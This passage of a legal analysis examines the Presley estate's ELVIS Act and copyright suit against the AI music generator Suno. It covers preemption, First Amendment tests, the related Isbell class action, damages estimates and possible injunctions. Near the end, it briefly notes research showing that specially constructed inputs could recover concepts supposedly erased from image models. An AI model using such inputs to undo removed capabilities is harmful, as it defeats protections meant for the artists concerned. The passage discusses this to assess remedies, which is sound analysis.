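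Passage of the bill would probably not disturb the plaintiffs' existing claim, and it would not give them a federal claim over songs that Suno has already generated. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts presume that a statute creating new liability applies only to later conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. If Suno kept producing Presley's voice after the bill took effect, the plaintiffs could ask to add a federal claim for those songs, provided the final text protected singers who died long ago.

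A federal claim would be particularly attractive in California. Donaldson describes the new right as federal intellectual property, which would bring it within Section 230's exception even under the interpretation in *CCBill*. Suno would then have no Section 230 defence to that claim, whoever created the song.

### Proposals to override state AI laws

Other proposals would restrict state AI laws without creating a federal right in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Musicians objected, partly because of the ELVIS Act. Blackburn and Cruz briefly agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws protecting a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Suno could have disputed whether the ELVIS Act met that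 condition. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also told officials to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules. The order listed some subjects that the draft should leave to the states, including child safety, but did not list voice protection.

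An executive order can't repeal a Tennessee statute, so this one doesn't directly affect the Elvis claim. The Justice Department could sue Tennessee or file a brief supporting Suno, but press coverage of the case mentions neither. As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have passed a general override.

If Congress does pass a ban on state AI laws, the exceptions will matter a great deal. The 2025 House ban exempted some generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as other technology. The ELVIS Act's protection of voice might qualify under similar wording, since it applies equally to a tribute singer in a commercial. The tool provision would be more vulnerable because it names algorithms and software, even though it also covers any "other technology, service or device".

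A ban on enforcement could also apply to a suit that had already begun. Suno would argue that a court enforces Tennessee's law by awarding damages under it, and the plaintiffs would answer that only state officials enforce the state's laws. Congress could settle the dispute by stating whether the ban applied to private claims and pending cases. If it clearly applied to both, the plaintiffs might lose the ELVIS Act claim even for songs that Suno generated before the ban.

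## Free speech and the Act's exceptions

Even if no federal statute displaces the claim, Suno can invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which overrides conflicting state laws and covers music, including music for sale. Tennessee's legislators anticipated this defence by listing exceptions in section 47-25-1107 of the state's code.

### The exceptions and their condition

Since July 2024, that section has treated these uses of a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness as fair:

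- use in a news, public affairs or sports broadcast or account
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody
- portraying people as themselves in an audiovisual work, unless the makers intend it to pass as an authentic recording of them and it does
- fleeting or incidental use
- advertising for any of these works

All of the Act's exceptions apply only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use, so they have little independent effect. If the First Amendment protects a parody, the parodist would win without the exception, and if it doesn't, the exception doesn't apply. The list of exceptions also can't limit constitutional protection, so a sincere musical tribute that fits none of the categories might still be protected speech. A judge may treat the list as a guide to the uses legislators wanted to allow, but would still have to decide the constitutional question.

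The 2024 amendment may have weakened the exception for news and sports, which previously did not require the use to be constitutionally protected. In *Marshall v. ESPN*, the case about college athletes, the old exception gave the judge a simple reason to reject the statutory claim, because the games were sports broadcasts. A broadcaster now also has to win a constitutional argument, which is slower and more expensive.

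The audiovisual exception would suit a film like Baz Luhrmann's *Elvis* (2022), in which Austin Butler sang some of Presley's songs himself. It probably doesn't help Suno, because the Act uses the federal copyright definition of an audiovisual work, which requires a series of related images. A song with one cover picture doesn't meet that definition.

The exception for incidental uses seems to concern the particular use, and a voice that sings a whole song isn't incidental to that song. Suno might still call Presley's voice incidental because he is one of thousands of singers its model could imitate. Electronic Arts made a similar argument in *Davis v. Electronic Arts* (2015), after putting thousands of former football players in a video game. The Ninth Circuit rejected it because realistic players were central to the product.

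### How courts weigh identity against speech

The Supreme Court has decided only one case about the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977). Hugo Zacchini's human cannonball act at an Ohio fair lasted about 15 seconds. A television reporter filmed the whole act, although Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed it on the evening news. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not excuse the station from paying him. The majority reasoned that people who could watch the entire act at home had less reason to buy a ticket, and that performers need some reward for developing an act.

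*Zacchini* supports the idea that a state may protect the economic value of a performance, even against the news media. But the Court stressed that the station had broadcast Zacchini's own performance in full, so the ruling gives less guidance about an imitation or a song the singer never performed.

California's Supreme Court developed a more general test in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). Gary Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing on prints and T-shirts. The court asked whether the celebrity's likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. Saderup lost because his drawing, though skilful, was a conventional portrait. For close cases, the court suggested also asking whether the work's market value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the work is probably transformative, which means the First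 Amendment protects it.

Courts have since applied the transformative-use test to several video games:

| Case | What the game contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kirby v. Sega* (2006) | A dancing reporter in the 25th century, allegedly based on the singer Kierin Kirby | Protected, because Sega had created a new character |
| *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011) | Realistic figures of a rock band that players could make perform other groups' songs | Not protected |
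| *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013) | A college quarterback with his real physical details and playing history | Not protected |
| *Keller v. Electronic Arts* (2013) | Another college quarterback, on a realistic football field | Not protected |

*No Doubt* is the most useful case for the Elvis plaintiffs. Activision had surrounded the band with much creative work, and its figures could perform songs the band never had. The California appeals court found this insufficient because the figures were still exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. In *Hart* and *Keller*, the courts also gave little weight to players' ability to alter the athletes. Suno could therefore struggle to rely on its users' creative choices. But these cases were about how people looked, and nobody knows how well the test works for a voice.

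A judge applying Tennessee law doesn't have to use the California test. But the California court derived it from the First Amendment, and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee, drew on it in *ETW v. Jireh Publishing* (2003) when it protected a painting of Tiger Woods surrounded by past golf champions. Suno may prefer *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case about a soldier who said *The Hurt Locker* was based on his life. The court held that applying California's publicity law to the film would restrict speech because of its content, which the state could not justify. It distinguished *Zacchini* and *Keller* because those defendants had taken the economic value of a performance or a public persona. Presley's voice clearly has economic value too.

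Unlike the commercials that imitated Bette Midler and Tom Waits, Suno's songs are not advertisements, and advertising gets less constitutional protection than art. The ELVIS Act's publication provision requires no commercial purpose, so it covers songs that advertise nothing. It therefore needs a stronger constitutional justification than a ban on sound-alike commercials.

Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is speech or, if it is, whose speech it is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. Suno could make the same argument on behalf of people who want to make and hear songs. Claiming the songs as its own expression would undercut its argument that the user, not the company, is using Presley's voice.

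### Three songs in Presley's voice

If a comedian wrote a song about the souvenir trade at Graceland and had Suno perform it in Presley's voice, the song would fit the Act's categories of comment and parody because it comments on Presley and the business built around him. The First Amendment would very probably protect it. In *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996), a federal appeals court protected trading cards that mocked baseball stars, partly because celebrities rarely license ridicule of themselves. A parody also has to imitate its target closely enough for people to recognise it. The argument for protection is somewhat weaker if the song uses Presley's voice to mock someone else. The Act covers satire too, but a judge might ask why the satirist needed his voice in particular.

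A new love song in Presley's voice is a harder case. It isn't news, comment or parody, so Suno would have to argue that the voice is raw material for a new work. In Suno's favor, the words and melody may be entirely original, and a user may have written the lyrics for a spouse. But Presley became famous by singing love songs, and after *No Doubt* a new song may not be enough.

One way to apply *Comedy III*'s question about market value is to ask whether people would still want the song if an anonymous baritone sang it. If they would, the song has value of its own, and the First Amendment defence looks fairly good. If they wouldn't, they mostly wanted Elvis. The plaintiffs would probably win a case over a routine ballad that somebody requested only to hear him sing it. The result is less predictable for a song with carefully written lyrics, because a court would be restricting the user's own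 words along with the voice.

The speech defence is weakest for a near-copy of a known performance, such as a new rendition of "Can't Help Falling in Love" that follows Presley's 1961 phrasing almost breath by breath. Such a recording adds very little, and it could substitute for the original, which was the harm that concerned the Court in *Zacchini*. The judge who considered The Big El Show in 1981 rejected a similar defence because the stage show mostly copied Presley's act. Purpose can still matter. The exception for scholarship would probably apply if a musicologist generated the same recording to demonstrate Presley's breathing in a lecture.

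The court may have to make this judgment many times, because there are nearly 50 exhibits and a good defence for one song does not protect another.

### The class action led by Jason Isbell

On 31 August 2026, before the Elvis suit, Jason Isbell filed a related suit against Suno in Massachusetts with the singer David Lowery of Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. Their complaint, *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), contains no copyright claim. One of its 17 counts is under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, and the other 16 are under the publicity laws of California, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Tennessee, Texas, Washington and Puerto Rico.

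The plaintiffs want to represent musicians, famous or not, whose names Suno accepts as prompts. They allege that Suno took these musicians' identities during training, when it paired recordings with performers' names and stored the resulting associations in the model's parameters. They separately allege that Suno then sold access to those identities by making each name work as what they call a "retrieval key". On this theory, Suno broke the law before any user typed anything. The plaintiffs concede that Suno's exact methods aren't fully public, and they describe how such models usually work.

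Its demonstrations vary in strength. The prompt "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song with a male singer and Forsyth's name as the title. "Ed Calle" produced Latin jazz and a picture of a saxophone among palm trees. These results show that the system associated the names with the right kind of music, which is consistent with Suno's description of names as shorthand for genre. The Buddy Guy example is more relevant to a voice claim because the plaintiffs say the vocal resembles his timbre, register and phrasing.

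They also describe a feature that lets subscribers save a generated vocal and reuse it. After the prompt "The Chicks" produced a country song with layered female harmonies, someone saved the vocals and used them in a Ford advertising jingle. If the voices are recognisable, this is very close to what Ford's agency did to Bette Midler, except that nobody had to hire a singer.

The plaintiffs do sue under the law that the ELVIS Act amended, although the complaint never names the Act. Count VI cites all of Tennessee's Personal Rights Protection Act, sections 47-25-1101 to 1108, and lists voice, which legislators added only in 2024, among the protected attributes. The count is very short and describes a ban on commercial or advertising use. The complaint mentions the tool provision only in a passage about class certification, and then only "to the extent pled". The Elvis suit therefore still seems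 likely to produce a fuller argument about the Act's newer provisions.

The proposed Tennessee class includes dead musicians who lived in the state when they died, if the owners of their rights have kept using those rights. Presley appears to meet those conditions. If Suno accepted his name as a prompt and the court approved such a class, his rights holders might have to decide whether to stay in it or opt out and pursue their own case. However, the definition refers to "estates, heirs, beneficiaries, or personal representatives", which may not include a company that bought its rights.

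### Is it protected speech to name a singer?

On 3 November, three days before the Elvis plaintiffs filed their suit, Suno asked the court to dismiss the Isbell suit. It argued that there is "nothing unlawful" about using a musician's name to describe a sound, as Klein reported, and that the First Amendment protects the practice.

That is plainly right when a name is used as a description. Critics call singers "Elvis-like", and bands advertise for a drummer who plays like John Bonham. A federal appeals court went further in *C.B.C. v. Major League Baseball Advanced Media* (2007), holding that the First Amendment protected a company that made money by using players' names and statistics in fantasy baseball games without a licence.

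The Isbell plaintiffs answer that they object to Suno making a musician's name activate something inside its own product, not to references. In their complaint, they accept that a streaming service can use a name to help people find a musician's work, and they disclaim any right to country, blues or another style. They say Suno's commercial conduct happens "upstream" of any creative purpose a user has.

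This distinction has some merit, but the First Amendment is still at issue. Publishers and game companies also make commercial decisions before anyone reads or plays their products, and courts still protect those products. The complaint is more careful in its list of classwide questions, which separates the extraction of musicians' attributes, their use in training, their storage in the model and their commercial deployment. A court could give a different answer for each.

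Suno's argument is also narrower than it may seem. A user may have every right to type "Elvis", but that doesn't decide whether Suno may return a song in his voice. Similarly, Ford's agency was free to say "Bette Midler" in the studio. The wrong was the recording that came out, not the agency's instructions to the backing singer.

The art website DeviantArt raised a similar defence in an artists' suit against image generators in the Northern District of California, where the Elvis case is pending. In its *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* brief, it argued that publicity claims over its AI product conflicted with the First Amendment. It relied on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants seek early dismissal of weak claims aimed at speech and recover their legal fees. The artists appear to have dropped those claims before the judge decided the constitutional question. Suno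 could try the same procedure, though it might first have to show that California's law applies to a Massachusetts company facing a claim under Tennessee law.

### The November order

A headline on 30 November reported that 16 artists had joined the Isbell suit "as judge denies dismissal". The order was almost certainly procedural rather than a ruling against Suno on the law.

The plaintiffs filed the amended complaint on 24 November, 21 days after Suno's motion. According to 송 (2026), in *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발*, that was the last day they could amend without Suno's consent or the court's permission. Judge Kelley denied the motion the next day, in an order that reportedly referred specifically to the amended complaint. The text of the order was not public when 송 wrote, but the amendment had probably made the motion moot. Judge Kelley is unlikely to have decided in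 a day, before Suno had answered the new complaint, whether 20 plaintiffs had valid claims under the laws of 15 jurisdictions.

The amendment was partly meant to answer Suno's arguments that the four original plaintiffs couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, and that none of them represented a dead musician. The new plaintiffs include residents of ten more states and the widows of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Ike Reilly, who lives in Illinois and says he recorded vocals there, strengthens the biometric claim. Suno had asked the court to dismiss that claim or pause it until David Woulard's Illinois case ended.

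All three members of The Chicks also joined, and the complaint now covers Suno's v6 model. Costa (2026), in *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, considers a claim about a specific current model harder to make but more significant, because customers are paying for it. None of these changes rebuts the free-speech defence. Under the federal rules, Suno ordinarily has 14 days to respond to an amended complaint, so its response would be due around 8 December unless the court allows more time.

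### Which Isbell arguments would help with Presley

The Elvis plaintiffs can borrow some of the Isbell arguments, but others depend on living musicians or on laws that they haven't invoked.

| Isbell argument | Use in the Elvis case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for recordings doesn't include the singer's identity | Strong | Sony owns Presley's best-known recordings, while the plaintiffs claim his identity |
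| Suno's commercial conduct comes before the user's creative choices | Moderate | It helps to show that Suno used the voice, but the finished song is still expression |
| A name retrieves a musician's characteristics | Moderate | It may explain why a vocal resembles Presley, but listeners still have to recognise the voice |
| Training itself takes a musician's identity | Weak | The ELVIS Act defines voice as a sound, and an objection to copying invites preemption |
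| A song, picture and description can together evoke a person | Weak under the Act | The Act protects listed attributes, not identity in general |
| Suno stored voiceprints without consent | None | The claim relies on Illinois law, for living residents of that state |

The fifth argument comes from *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had advertised its products with a robot in a wig and jewellery beside a game-show board. The Ninth Circuit let Vanna White, the show's hostess, sue under California common law although nobody could have mistaken the robot for her. The Elvis plaintiffs might use *White* to support their common-law claim, but they need it less than the Isbell plaintiffs do. The Elvis plaintiffs have recordings that allegedly contain Presley's voice, so they don't have to establish his identity through details such as palm trees and song titles.

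Those recordings also leave the Elvis plaintiffs more directly open to a First Amendment defence. They are asking a court to penalise songs, while the Isbell plaintiffs can describe their target as a commercial feature, a kind of paid index. Presley's death slightly weakens the Elvis plaintiffs' position, because he can no longer suffer embarrassment or lose work, and what remains is mostly his successors' economic interest. *Zacchini* treats that interest as legitimate, but it concerned a living performer who depended on his act for income.

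### The dispute over broad voice rights

Critics of broad voice rights worry that they would discourage speech. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting from his court's refusal to rehear *White*, objected that the decision had given celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them, and argued that creativity depends on borrowing from a rich public domain. By several accounts, Presley himself closely followed the singing on demonstration recordings by Otis Blackwell, who wrote "Don't Be Cruel" and "All Shook Up". A sufficiently broad voice right might have let Blackwell sue him.

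Jennifer Rothman, a law professor, raises another concern in her book *The Right of Publicity* (2018), arguing that people can lose control over their own identities when these rights are transferable. Under Tennessee law, a company can buy the rights to a dead singer's voice and control it for as long as the company keeps selling products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has objected to federal bills on related grounds, warning that companies could use such rights against lawful speech. Small creators would be especially vulnerable because many can't afford a lawsuit, even one they would win.

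Defenders reply that a voice right still lets anyone sing Presley's style of music, write about him or mention him in a song, and requires permission only for a recognisable copy of his voice. They also argue that a generator can make thousands of songs in an afternoon and compete with the singer it imitates, whereas a human mimic can make only a few records a year. The Human Artistry Campaign, a music-industry coalition that the Isbell complaint cites, wants companies to obtain separate permission for copyrighted works and for performers' voices. The singer FKA twigs, who had made a digital version of herself, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that artists should decide how such replicas are used.

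Defenders of a voice right can also make an argument from dignity, which doesn't depend on money. A cloned voice can make people appear to sing words they would have hated, and a disclaimer may be lost when the file is shared. If the singer is dead, the family may be the only people left who can object. Defenders can also point out that the performers with the most to lose are often obscure. The two voice actors who sued Lovo were freelancers, and people in their position might have little protection without a voice right.

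The defenders seem more persuasive about living performers, whose work and reputation are at stake. The critics have a better case than usual about Presley, because he has been dead for almost 50 years, his rights have no fixed end, and most of the benefit goes to a licensing business. But their argument about musical borrowing is weaker when the law protects a voice from close copying than when it protects a musical style.

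Some of the disagreement is about how the laws are drafted. At the same 2024 hearing, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association warned senators that a federal replica law could restrict legitimate films, and gave *Forrest Gump* as an example. That July, the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act introduced a revised bill, which the association endorsed. It exempted certain documentary, historical and critical uses outright, whereas in Tennessee a filmmaker or parodist must also show that the First Amendment protects the work.

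## What the plaintiffs could win

If the Elvis plaintiffs overcome Suno's free-speech defence, the court must still decide how much Suno owes them and what it must change. The ELVIS Act does not provide for statutory damages, which are amounts set by law that a plaintiff can collect without proving a loss. In this case, those damages come from federal copyright law. Some press coverage makes the voice claim look more valuable than it probably is. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* mentions the artists' "voice, image and likeness" and a demand for "hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages" in the same sentence.

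### The copyright money

Under the Copyright Act, a court can award $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Another plaintiff is asking Suno for the same maximum, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media*. The complaint in the Elvis case covers 859 works:

859 × $150,000 = $128,850,000

At the $750 minimum, the total would be $644,250. Kreps reported a $41 million demand against Anthropic, which comes from the same calculation with 274 songs.

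The $128.85 million is a maximum, which the Raleigh plaintiffs would share. An owner generally can't get statutory damages for a work registered only after the infringement began. The law allows one award per work, no matter how many Suno songs copied it. The two claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act could add as much as $2,500 for each act of circumvention and $25,000 for each removal of copyright information. With one violation of each kind per work, the total would be about $152 million.

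The plaintiffs could collect copyright damages even if a jury thought that no Suno vocal sounded like Presley, because those damages don't depend on the ELVIS Act. If Suno won the copyright claims, the plaintiffs would have to prove what the use of Presley's voice was worth.

### What the Act provides

Section 47-25-1106 of the Tennessee Code, as Right of Publicity Roadmap reproduces it, lets a court forbid further unauthorised use, seize equipment used in the violation, and impound materials while the case is pending. The court's final judgment can require the destruction "or other reasonable disposition" of offending materials. The plaintiffs can also recover their actual damages, plus any profits attributable to the use that the damages don't already cover.

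Section 47-25-1106 mentions "statutory damages" in a sentence about selling seized equipment to pay them, but it sets no amount. Counsel Stack's *Tennessee Statutes § 47-25-1106*, which gives the 2026 code, still includes the phrase. It probably just means damages awarded under the statute.

California's statute on dead celebrities, which the plaintiffs apparently haven't invoked, sets minimum damages of $10,000 for an unauthorised digital replica. If a court counted each of the nearly 50 exhibits separately, which isn't certain, the minimum would be almost $500,000.

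The Tennessee Act triples damages and adds lawyers' fees only when the victim is a member of the armed forces. Presley served in the US Army from 1958 to 1960, but the provision seems to protect only people serving when the violation happens. His rights holders would therefore pay their own lawyers on the voice claim.

Suno might object that the damages provision refers to what "an individual" suffered, and that Presley, who is dead, could not have suffered a financial loss. A court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would mean that heirs could never be compensated for violations of their right.

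The common-law claim might allow punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff. For these, Tennessee courts require clear and convincing evidence that the defendant acted intentionally, fraudulently, maliciously or recklessly. This may explain the accusation of malice and fraud in the passage that So quotes.

The Act's criminal offence is a Class A misdemeanour, punishable by up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and, for an individual, a fine of up to $2,500. Only state prosecutors can bring that charge, so it can't be part of this lawsuit. A related provision lets the state confiscate offending goods, but it covers tangible property, so it fits unlicensed T-shirts better than streamed audio.

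### Putting a price on an imitated voice

Tennessee courts require a plaintiff to prove with reasonable certainty that it suffered damage, but they accept estimates of the amount, according to the *Damages Compendium*, a guide in the *Defense Counsel Journal*. The plaintiffs could start their estimate with the fee Suno would have paid for a licence. Elvis Presley Enterprises is in the business of licensing Presley's identity, so it has many contracts for comparison. It has also sued an unlicensed seller of Elvis memorabilia under the same Tennessee statute, as Without My Consent's *Statutory Civil Law* records. But the licence fee for a mug or a T-shirt doesn't show what a licence for unlimited new songs would cost.

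Earlier sound-alike cases give some idea of the amounts. A jury awarded Bette Midler $400,000. Tom Waits won $375,000 in compensation for the voice claim and $2 million in punitive damages. Of the compensation, $200,000 was for injury to his feelings, which a company can't claim for Presley. The jury valued Waits's services at $100,000. Each case involved one advertising campaign, so neither award is easy to apply to a service that produces songs continuously.

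The alternative is to estimate Suno's profits from the voice. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* reports that Suno's two paid plans in the United States cost $8 and $24 a month. If all 2 million subscribers that Suno reported in February 2026 had the cheaper plan, its annual subscription revenue would be $192 million. The table uses that figure for two of its four estimates. Its licence fees, song counts and percentages are invented to show how the methods work.

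| Method | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat licence fee | $1 million a year from July 2024 to the lawsuit, 28 months later | About $2.3 million |
| Fee per song | 10,000 songs in Presley's voice at $2 each | $20,000 |
| Share of songs | One song in 2,000 has his voice | $96,000 a year, before costs |
| Subscribers gained | 0.5% of subscribers pay because they can get his voice | $960,000 a year, before costs |

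The choice of method matters more than the exact inputs. The plaintiffs would want a flat fee, arguing that Suno always had Presley's voice available, regardless of how often people used it. Suno would want to count songs. The subscriber method most closely fits the statutory phrase "attributable to", but the plaintiffs would need a survey or internal data to show why people subscribed.

Suno would also subtract its costs, and it may not have made a profit. Under the Copyright Act, the copyright owner has to prove only the infringer's revenue, and the infringer then has to prove its expenses. The ELVIS Act has no such rule, although a court might borrow it. Suno's $5.4 billion valuation doesn't show that it profited from Presley's voice, because it reflects what investors think the company will be worth. A loss wouldn't protect Suno from liability, since the ELVIS Act makes profit irrelevant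 to liability, and the plaintiffs could still claim the licence fee.

All these estimates are far below $128.85 million. Assuming a higher fee or more songs could produce a much larger number, but those assumptions would need supporting evidence.

### What an order could require of a model

An injunction may be worth more to the plaintiffs than damages, because it could force Suno to change its product. Press reports describe the requested injunction and destruction order mainly in terms of copyrighted works, so it isn't clear what the plaintiffs want Suno to do about the voice.

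To get an injunction, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that money alone isn't an adequate remedy, as the Supreme Court required for patent injunctions in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). That is slightly harder for a company that sells permission to use Presley's identity, because those sales suggest that money can compensate it. The company can answer that a licensor needs to choose which products carry his voice, and that suing over each new song would be impractical.

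The least disruptive order would make Suno block prompts and lyrics that ask for Presley. Suno kept its existing block on artists' names for v6, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). A stricter filter could catch misspellings and nicknames, but not a request for a 1950s ballad that happens to produce his voice. The filter could also block harmless songs that mention Elvis.

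Screening the finished audio would address the voice itself. Suno already uses Audible Magic, Musixmatch and ACRCloud to screen content, according to AI Musicpreneur, a website about making music with AI. Such companies mostly match audio or lyrics against databases of existing works, so their usual checks could miss a new song in an imitated voice. To catch one, Suno would need speaker-recognition software that compared each vocal with genuine Presley recordings and rejected any above a set similarity score.

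Suppose, for illustration, that Suno generates a million songs a day and 500 have Presley's voice. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 475 songs with his voice and miss 25. It would also block 9,995 songs without his voice, about 21 for every song it correctly blocked.

Wrongly flagging a generated song is less serious than it sounds, because Suno's model picks sounds partly at random. The system could discard the song and generate another, often without the user noticing. The mistake matters more to a man who uploads his own singing and happens to sound like Presley. The filter also couldn't distinguish a protected parody from a routine love song, so the order would need to give users a way to appeal.

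Retraining the model on different data is the most drastic option. If the Isbell plaintiffs are right about Suno's training, retraining might remove the model's link between a musician's name and voice, which a filter would leave in place.

There is reason to doubt that retraining would be enough. *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) quotes Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, as saying that the company trained v6 from scratch without data from Universal or Sony. He also said Suno would retire its older models on launch day, 9 September, so the plaintiffs' October example presumably came from v6. If that output imitates Presley as they allege, the imitation survived retraining without his record company's catalogue, though this is only one example.

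Suno also adjusts its models based on which of the two versions of each song users prefer. If users who ask for rockabilly tend to pick the more Elvis-like version, the models' output could come to sound more like him even without his recordings in the training data.

Engineers can try to remove one ability from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Rohit Gandikota and colleagues did this for artists' styles in an image generator in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). Later that year, Minh Pham and colleagues showed that specially constructed inputs could recover concepts that several such methods had supposedly erased. These results may not apply to a singer's voice in a music model, but a judge should be wary of a promise that the voice has been permanently removed.

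The plaintiffs could ask the court to order the model destroyed. The Act covers moulds, master recordings and "other articles by means of which such materials may be reproduced", and a model that generates Presley's voice arguably fits. But the court has discretion, and it is unlikely to order the destruction of a model used for millions of unrelated songs if a filter could block most imitations of Presley's voice. Destroying the training copies of Presley's songs is a separate request, which depends on the copyright claims.

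### Users outside Tennessee

An injunction would bind Suno, its staff and anyone who knowingly helps it disobey, but ordinarily not a user in Ohio who has no part in the case. That leaves open whether the court could make Suno refuse that user's request.

A court with jurisdiction over Suno can order it to change its service everywhere, but an order shouldn't go much further than the law it enforces. If the ELVIS Act covers only songs connected to Tennessee, Suno could ask for an order limited to users in the state. It could estimate users' locations from their internet connections and billing addresses, though some would hide their location. It would also have to stop people in Tennessee from playing public songs made elsewhere.

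Suno can limit a filter to Tennessee, but retraining changes the model for everyone unless Suno runs a separate version for that state. That gives Suno another argument against a retraining order. Suno might still choose to filter nationwide because that would be simpler.

A court order against Suno would not retrieve songs that users had already downloaded and posted elsewhere. Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno has committed to audio watermarking and capped monthly downloads. A watermark could help trace a song back to Suno, but a streaming service would still have to remove the song.

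### The Warner settlement

A licence could deal with some of these problems. Warner Music Group, one of the record companies that sued Suno in June 2024, settled on 25 November 2025 and became Suno's partner, according to *Warner Music, Suno Settle AI Suit, Unveil Partnership* (Varona, 2025). The companies said that artists and songwriters would have "full control" over whether and how new AI music used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. In a statement printed in TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called this an opt-in, so a singer who does nothing should be left out.

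The settlement also required Suno to launch licensed models and retire its old ones (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Warner got by contract a commitment that the Elvis plaintiffs might struggle to get from a judge, although retiring a model isn't the same as destroying it.

The deal had produced a licensing scheme for recordings by September, but the promised market in singers' voices had not yet opened. In *Introducing v6* (2026), Shulman, Suno's chief executive, said the company was still developing "opt-in experiences built around individual artists", with payment for those who took part. Brody said that Suno would share some revenue with its partners from launch day and leave them to distribute it. Neither Warner nor BMG has disclosed what individual artists will receive, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI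 music models from scratch with licensed music*.

Once it opens, its fees could help a court estimate what Presley's voice is worth. Each side would dispute the comparison. Suno could argue that the fees are inflated because they were agreed to end a lawsuit, while the plaintiffs could argue that they are too low for Presley because few living singers are as valuable.

Suno would need permission from Elvis Presley Enterprises to use Presley's voice, which Warner's deal doesn't cover, and a separate deal with Sony to train on his best-known recordings. However, the publisher Round Hill, another client of the Elvis plaintiffs' lead lawyer, has said it doesn't intend to settle its own suit against Suno.
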